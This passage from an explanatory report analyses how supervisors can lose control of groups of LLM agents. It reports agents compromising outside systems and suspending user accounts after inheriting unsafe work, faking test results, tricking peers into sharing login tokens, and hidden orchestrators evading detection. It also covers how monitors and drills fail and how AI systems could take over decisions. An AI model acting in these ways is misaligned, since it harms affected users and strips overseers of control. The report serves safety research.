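Clear limits at the start can also have a large effect. OpenAI found that agents compromised systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the prompt and software of its coding product, Codex. This result is preliminary, and it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed, because OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together. It also doesn't show whether the instructions would work on agents that had already joined a group.

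The July agents' reasons for not reporting suggest that agents need a tool for reaching a person who can act, and instructions that make reporting part of the job. But a way to reach humans is not enough on its own. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, one model asked for approval even after its summary no longer contained the rules, while another with the same summary suspended five user accounts.

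People also have to respond to the reports. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but a short pause is usually much less disruptive than repairing another company's systems.

**Limits on inherited memory.** Ending a run does not remove what the agent left for others, such as the keys and code that later agents reused on 19 July. Developers could delete credentials at the end of each run and pass on only results that a person or an automated test has checked. New agents would then have to repeat some useful work.

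Wiping an agent's memory also leaves the model's habits in place. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist harmful influence through unverified channels. If this training goes too far, an agent might ignore a peer that has found a real problem.

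## Can intervention fail before anything wrong can be seen?

In principle, an intervention can stop working before any problem is visible. Experiments show that models with clean records on ordinary tasks often continue another agent's unsafe work, so a group can be vulnerable without showing it. But nobody has documented a running group that messages could no longer correct before it showed any sign of trouble. In the failures that researchers have examined closely, there were usually visible signs that nobody acted on.

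### The timing condition

Whether an intervention comes too late depends on when three things happen:

- **First trace.** Evidence of the problem appears in something the supervisor could read, such as a log.
- **Alarm.** A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another model, flags the problem.
- **Deadline.** This is the last moment at which a given intervention would still redirect the group.

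The intervention fails if people can respond to the alarm only after the deadline. If the problem left no trace before the deadline, it was unobservable in time, and no monitor could have helped. If it left a trace before the deadline but the alarm came afterward, it was unobserved, and a better monitor might have caught it in time.

Suppose one of 1,000 agents adopts a bad strategy, such as faking test results, and the number of adopters doubles every hour. There are then N adopters after log₂ N hours. Suppose also that a corrective message works only while there are fewer than 100 adopters, and that the harm becomes visible at 500.

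| Event | Adopters | Hours since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First agent adopts the strategy | 1 | 0 |
| Messages stop working | 100 | 6.6 |
| Harm becomes visible | 500 | 9.0 |
| Every agent has adopted it | 1,000 | 10.0 |

Messages stop working 2.3 hours before anyone can see harm. These numbers are only illustrative, and measured values of critical mass vary too widely to support a fixed limit of 100. Growth would probably also slow as fewer agents remained to recruit. On a standard S-shaped growth curve, messages stop working after 6.8 hours and harm becomes visible after 10.0, which lengthens the gap to 3.2 hours.

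People also need time to respond. If reading the alarm and writing a correction takes an hour, the correction arrives when every agent has already adopted the strategy. To leave an hour for the response, the alarm would have to come before 50 agents had adopted it, and to leave two hours, before 25 had.

Slower growth makes these delays less important. If adopters doubled once a day, an alarm at 97 adopters would leave just over an hour before the group reached 100. But however slow the growth, an alarm at 500 comes too late for messages to work, because the group always passes 100 first. A supervisor in this position needs to monitor for adoption instead of harm. Evidence of adoption may already be in the first adopter's messages.

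The answer changes if the supervisor can end runs. Suppose ending runs works until the strategy has 800 adopters, when it first damages an outside system. The strategy reaches that point after 9.6 hours, about 41 minutes after the alarm, which leaves enough time for a half-hour response but not a one-hour response.

### How unsafe work spreads

The example assumes that a bad strategy spreads. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, uses epidemic theory to describe when this could happen. Mutation means that an agent on a legitimate task comes up with an unsafe strategy by itself. Contagion means that another agent receives the strategy and adopts it. Recovery means that an affected agent returns to safe behaviour, or that someone isolates or resets it.

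Even rare mutations become likely in a large group. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, 1,000 agents that make 50 independent decisions each have a 99.3% chance of at least one mutation. In the simplest version of the model, where all agents are alike, the strategy's spread then depends on the reproduction number:

R₀ = d × q

Here d is the average number of agents that an affected agent passes its work to before it recovers, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the strategy. Suppose each affected agent passes its work to exactly four others. If 20% of recipients adopt the strategy, R₀ is 0.8, and a chain reaches five agents on average before it dies out. If 40% adopt it, R₀ is 1.6 and the strategy can spread through much of the group, although about 23% of chains still die out by chance.

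Tests on ordinary tasks mostly measure mutation. They provide little information about q, so a group could pass every test even if a single mutation would spread widely through it.

To study adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 work scenarios, such as issuing refunds, protecting medical records and shutting down a model. Each agent had tools for inspecting the situation, one tool for a prohibited action and one for a safe solution. A protected log recorded what the agent did, and only completed prohibited actions counted as harm.

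Each model faced every scenario as a normal task, as a direct harmful request, and as unfinished work inherited from another agent. In the inherited work, the earlier agent had proposed the prohibited action but not carried it out. The new agent's only current instruction was "Continue".

| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
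| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

This is strong evidence that clean behaviour on ordinary tasks does not show whether a model is susceptible. There is weaker evidence that inherited work is more dangerous than a direct request, because each model tried each scenario only once per condition and the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four models.

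The four models rank in the same order in both of the last two columns, so a developer could still have used direct requests to find the most susceptible ones. However, the developer would have underestimated how often some of them caused harm after a handoff.

### Partial handoffs

Wu and colleagues also gave two of the models only part of the earlier agent's work:

| Share of the earlier work | Harm by GLM-5.3-flash | Harm by DeepSeek-V4-flash |
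|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 5% | 0% |
| About 50% | 20% | 0% |
| About 75% | 5% | 0% |
| All | 40% | 85% |

Neither model showed a steady rise that could have served as a warning. A tester who gradually exposed DeepSeek-V4-flash to more of the unsafe work and counted only harm would have seen none until the last step.

But DeepSeek-V4-flash had not resisted the unsafe work. It never completed the safe solution in its 60 partial runs, timing out in 22 and leaving the other 38 unresolved. A tester who also counted safe completions would have noticed that something was wrong.

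Whether the handoff contains a fully specified action seems to matter more than how much text it contains. With GLM-5.3-flash, six of the 22 partial runs in which the handoff ended with a complete tool command were harmful, compared with none of the 38 in which it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. If this pattern holds in larger tests, software could reduce the risk by requesting fresh authorisation whenever one agent inherits another's pending command.

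Wu and colleagues stress that they did not show a self-sustaining outbreak. They supplied the unsafe work themselves and observed only one handoff, so they did not test whether agents would pass it on. The results that showed no harm are also imprecise, since zero harmful runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%.

A separate test checked whether agents meant to work alone could reach each other. In one public testing tool, two supposedly separate environments could exchange data over the default network. This does not show that agents would find the connection.

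### Forecasts from ordinary behaviour

A supervisor may be able to learn how a group will respond to pressure before anything goes wrong. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had groups of 12 agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. Tests of isolated agents were a poor guide to how agents behaved in groups. An isolated agent was about 4 percentage points more likely to dismiss one of two similar alerts than the other, but in groups the difference was 28 points in the opposite direction.

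The groups' own logs were much more useful. From runs without any attack, Magistrali and Shani measured how often an agent dismissed the alert after seeing between zero and five dismissals in its last five interactions. They then calculated how the ordinary agents would respond to members that always dismissed it, and recorded these forecasts before running the attacks:

| Members that always dismissed | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
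|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The forecasts were very close, but the task was simple. The prompt rewarded agents for matching their partners, and the alert was a borderline case, so dismissing it was not clearly wrong.

In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) predicted a tipping point for groups answering questions with right answers. Groups tended to settle on a wrong answer when fewer than about 36% to 39% of agents started with the right one. Hu calculated this range from measurements of single agents, without fitting it to the groups' results. In the cases Hu checked, a correct minority lost 71% to 100% of the time.

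The members of such a group agree more as the group goes wrong, so a monitor that treats disagreement as the sign of trouble would raise fewer and fewer warnings.

### Invisible orchestrators

Some researchers look for warnings in what agents write privately. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, ran a preregistered experiment of 365 runs with five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents each. The groups had one of three structures:

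- **Visible leader.** Everyone knew which agent led the team.
- **Invisible orchestrator.** One agent secretly coordinated the group, and its edited summaries reached the workers as updates to team policy. The workers' prompts described them as equal members.
- **No leader.** All five agents were equals.

Some groups received only these role descriptions, and others also received long ethical instructions. In 180 runs, the agents discussed how to respond to an automated facility that made increasingly coercive demands. They could speak publicly or write a private monologue. In the other 185 runs, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of them.

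Fukui's main measure, the "dissociation index", adds the share of private monologue to a count of protective words and subtracts a count of sexual words, with all three on a common scale. Among groups with ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with an invisible orchestrator and −0.34 with a visible leader, a difference of about one standard deviation. Private monologue made up 44% of the orchestrators' actions and 11% of their workers'. In the code review, every group received credit for finding at least one planted error. Fukui concludes that invisible orchestration distorted the agents' internal states in a way that output tests could not detect.

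That conclusion does not follow from the data. A monologue is also text that the model produces, and the index only counts words, so it does not show what state produced them. The orchestrators' silence may have a simpler explanation. Their prompt stated that members did not know the orchestrators existed and could not directly see their statements, which is a good reason to say less in public.

The comparison with the code review is also weak. Fukui measured private text on one task and performance on another, and the second task was too easy to reveal differences between groups. Fukui scored the runs by searching for keywords, and all 60 runs with an error-free specification also produced at least one match.

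Fukui acknowledges that the keyword measures are not clinical constructs and that the difference between tasks may explain part of the result. Fukui registered the study after collecting some of the data but before analyzing any of it, and the finding about the orchestrators' monologues was not part of the registered plan.

In Hu's results, a classifier given models' written reasons for changing an answer did no better than chance at detecting whether the change had made the answer worse. Private text may still contain useful evidence, such as an explicit plan to cheat, but researchers need to check that it predicts what agents do.

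Fukui's experiment suggests that agents may not know who is leading them. A keyword search found no worker that had noticed the orchestrator. Asking a group's members who is in charge may therefore not reveal a hidden leader.

### Riedl's test for coordination

Riedl offers a test that uses only the agents' actions. In the guessing game, ten agents each propose a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to react differently.

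The test uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. One version compares the group with its members:

S = I(V_now; V_next) − [I(X₁; V_next) + … + I(Xₙ; V_next)]

V is the group's total error, and X₁ to Xₙ are the agents' current guesses, each adjusted for an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the group's current state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions added together.

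For a simpler example, suppose two agents choose heads or tails, and V is whether their choices match. Each agent's choices look random, but the pair alternates between matching and differing. Either agent's choice alone gives 0 bits of information about whether the pair will match next time. Knowing whether the pair matches now gives 1 bit, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

To rule out chance patterns, Riedl compares the real scores with scores from shuffled data. Some shuffles mix up which agent made which guess, and others shift the agents' guesses in time relative to one another.

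Across 600 runs, Riedl found strong evidence of group-level structure. But only about 3.5% of individual runs passed the usual 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. A supervisor judging a single group would learn little from a run this short.

The test could also miss a group that follows a leader. Suppose ten agents all copy a leader that alternates between yes and no. Any one agent's choice perfectly predicts the group's next choice, so S = 1 − 10 = −9 even though the group is fully coordinated. Riedl notes that such overlap between agents can make the score negative.

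A high score doesn't indicate misconduct either, since good teams also coordinate. Such measures could be more useful for agents that should have no contact, because unexplained coordination between them is a warning. The supervisor would need comparison runs, because copies of one model may behave alike without communicating. The supervisor can check more directly by putting a unique marker in one agent's environment and seeing whether another agent can read it, as Wu and colleagues did in their audit.

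Other researchers look for critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. *Human Values Matter* (2026) used this sign to judge how close simulated communities of agents were to a tipping point. The sign may not work well outside simulations. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that it gave no useful warning of the collapse of honey bee colonies.

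### Predicting loss of control

Warnings during a run may come too late, so developers can try to estimate the risk beforehand. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, on the grounds that loss of control becomes fully observable only after containment has failed, when prevention may no longer be possible.

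The framework scores a model on three factors: misaligned motives, the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It divides these into 13 aspects, such as power-seeking and deception, and measures them with 29 tasks. The overall score is the product of the three factor scores, so a model that scores 0.5 on each gets 0.125, and a model that never evades monitoring gets 0 however capable it is.

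Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with the behaviour of 13 models in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved a harmful goal and a monitor missed it. The correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It fell to 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios. The score therefore identifies risky models better than it predicts where a particular model will fail.

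The correlation is high partly because each scenario combined aspects that the score already measured. Some prompts also pushed the model towards the harmful action. In one, an agent's instructions were to keep a secret copy of an exploit, which is code for attacking software. The result is good evidence that shorter tests can predict behaviour in longer simulations, but it does not show how often models would take harmful actions unprompted.

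The scores did help reduce risk. Training one model on its weakest points cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced it to 22%.

The correlation was 0.64 for one set of scenarios involving several agents, such as one in which an agent tricks a peer with more access into sharing its login token. But the framework scores individual models, so it does not measure whether a group has come to depend on one agent or when messages will stop working.

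### Gradual loss of human agency

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes a slower process that may involve no visible harm. The model, developed for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members that can settle a decision if they agree.

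Suppose five people decide by majority vote. If AI systems replace two of them, the remaining three people still have a majority and can decide on their own. If an AI system replaces a third person, the AI systems have the majority and can decide without any human. All three replacements may look equally minor, and the decisions may be as good as before, but the third replacement removes the humans' power to change course.

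Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many decisive coalitions there are, how small they can be and who belongs to them. Their model has three ways for humans to lose influence:

- Humans lose their roles in decisions.
- AI systems gain decision-making power.
- AI systems control which options reach the humans.

The last of these could happen even if humans cast every vote. If agent 2 decides which plans the supervisor sees, the supervisor may choose freely among plans that all suit agent 2. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this kind of influence practically invisible, because people would not know about the options they never saw.

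The model ends with a single coalition deciding everything. Boudreaux gives three reasons why humans might not recover from this if AI systems made up that coalition: recovery would depend on the systems giving power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly.

This is a formal model, not evidence that such a loss has happened. It is useful to supervisors because it identifies things to measure before any harm occurs. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. However, the override rate may also fall because the recommendations have improved.

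### Unobservable or unobserved?

In many failures, evidence of the error appears early enough, but nobody uses it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In 31% of all runs, a deviation was flagged but the error remained.

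These were task errors rather than misconduct, and no agent had a reason to hide them. A language model annotated the runs knowing that they had failed, so the evidence may look clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Still, the results suggest that better use of existing records would catch many problems. The July incident also left early signs before the attack on Hugging Face, including an outage of OpenAI's package store on 4 July.

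Monitors that catch misbehavior early can also raise many false alarms. *StepShield* (2026) measured how soon monitors flagged agents after they started to misbehave. The best monitor caught 34% within one step, 59% within three and 91% within ten, but it also flagged 36% of harmless runs. If 81 of 1,000 runs were harmful, roughly the share in the paper's test set, this monitor would raise about 335 false alarms. A supervisor who had to investigate them all might respond too late to the harmful runs.

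Even a correct prediction that an agent will fail helps only if the agent responds well to correction. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found that this response mattered more than the accuracy of the prediction. Interrupting agents that usually succeeded made their results worse, while interrupting agents that usually failed improved their results by only about 1 to 3 percentage points.

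### After messages fail

Intervening at the infrastructure level can still work after messages fail. In the epidemic model, isolating affected agents sooner reduces how many others they reach. If 40% of recipients adopt a strategy, cutting the average number of handoffs per affected agent from four to two lowers R₀ from 1.6 to 0.8, so the chain should die out.

Magistrali and Shani's experiment also suggests that a group can recover when its membership changes. When they removed or replaced the agents that always dismissed the alert, the ordinary agents' average behaviour moved back towards its original level, even after 30 rounds of pressure. But in all four runs where they removed those agents at the moment of capture without replacing them, at least three-quarters of the group later dismissed the alert again for a time.

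Ending the runs also has a deadline, because it cannot undo changes to outside systems. Regular drills could warn a supervisor early that messages have stopped working, which would leave more time to end the runs. In the example of 1,000 agents, suppose the supervisor sends a test instruction every two hours, and the test works only when a real correction would. The drills succeed at two, four and six hours and fail at eight, an hour before harm becomes visible. A supervisor who takes an hour to respond could still end the runs before the deadline at 9.6 hours.

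A drill is informative only if obeying it is about as hard as obeying a real correction. Agents might readily change the format of a report but refuse to drop a plan they have nearly finished. The test instruction should therefore require them to give up something that matters to their task, so they will lose some useful work in each drill.
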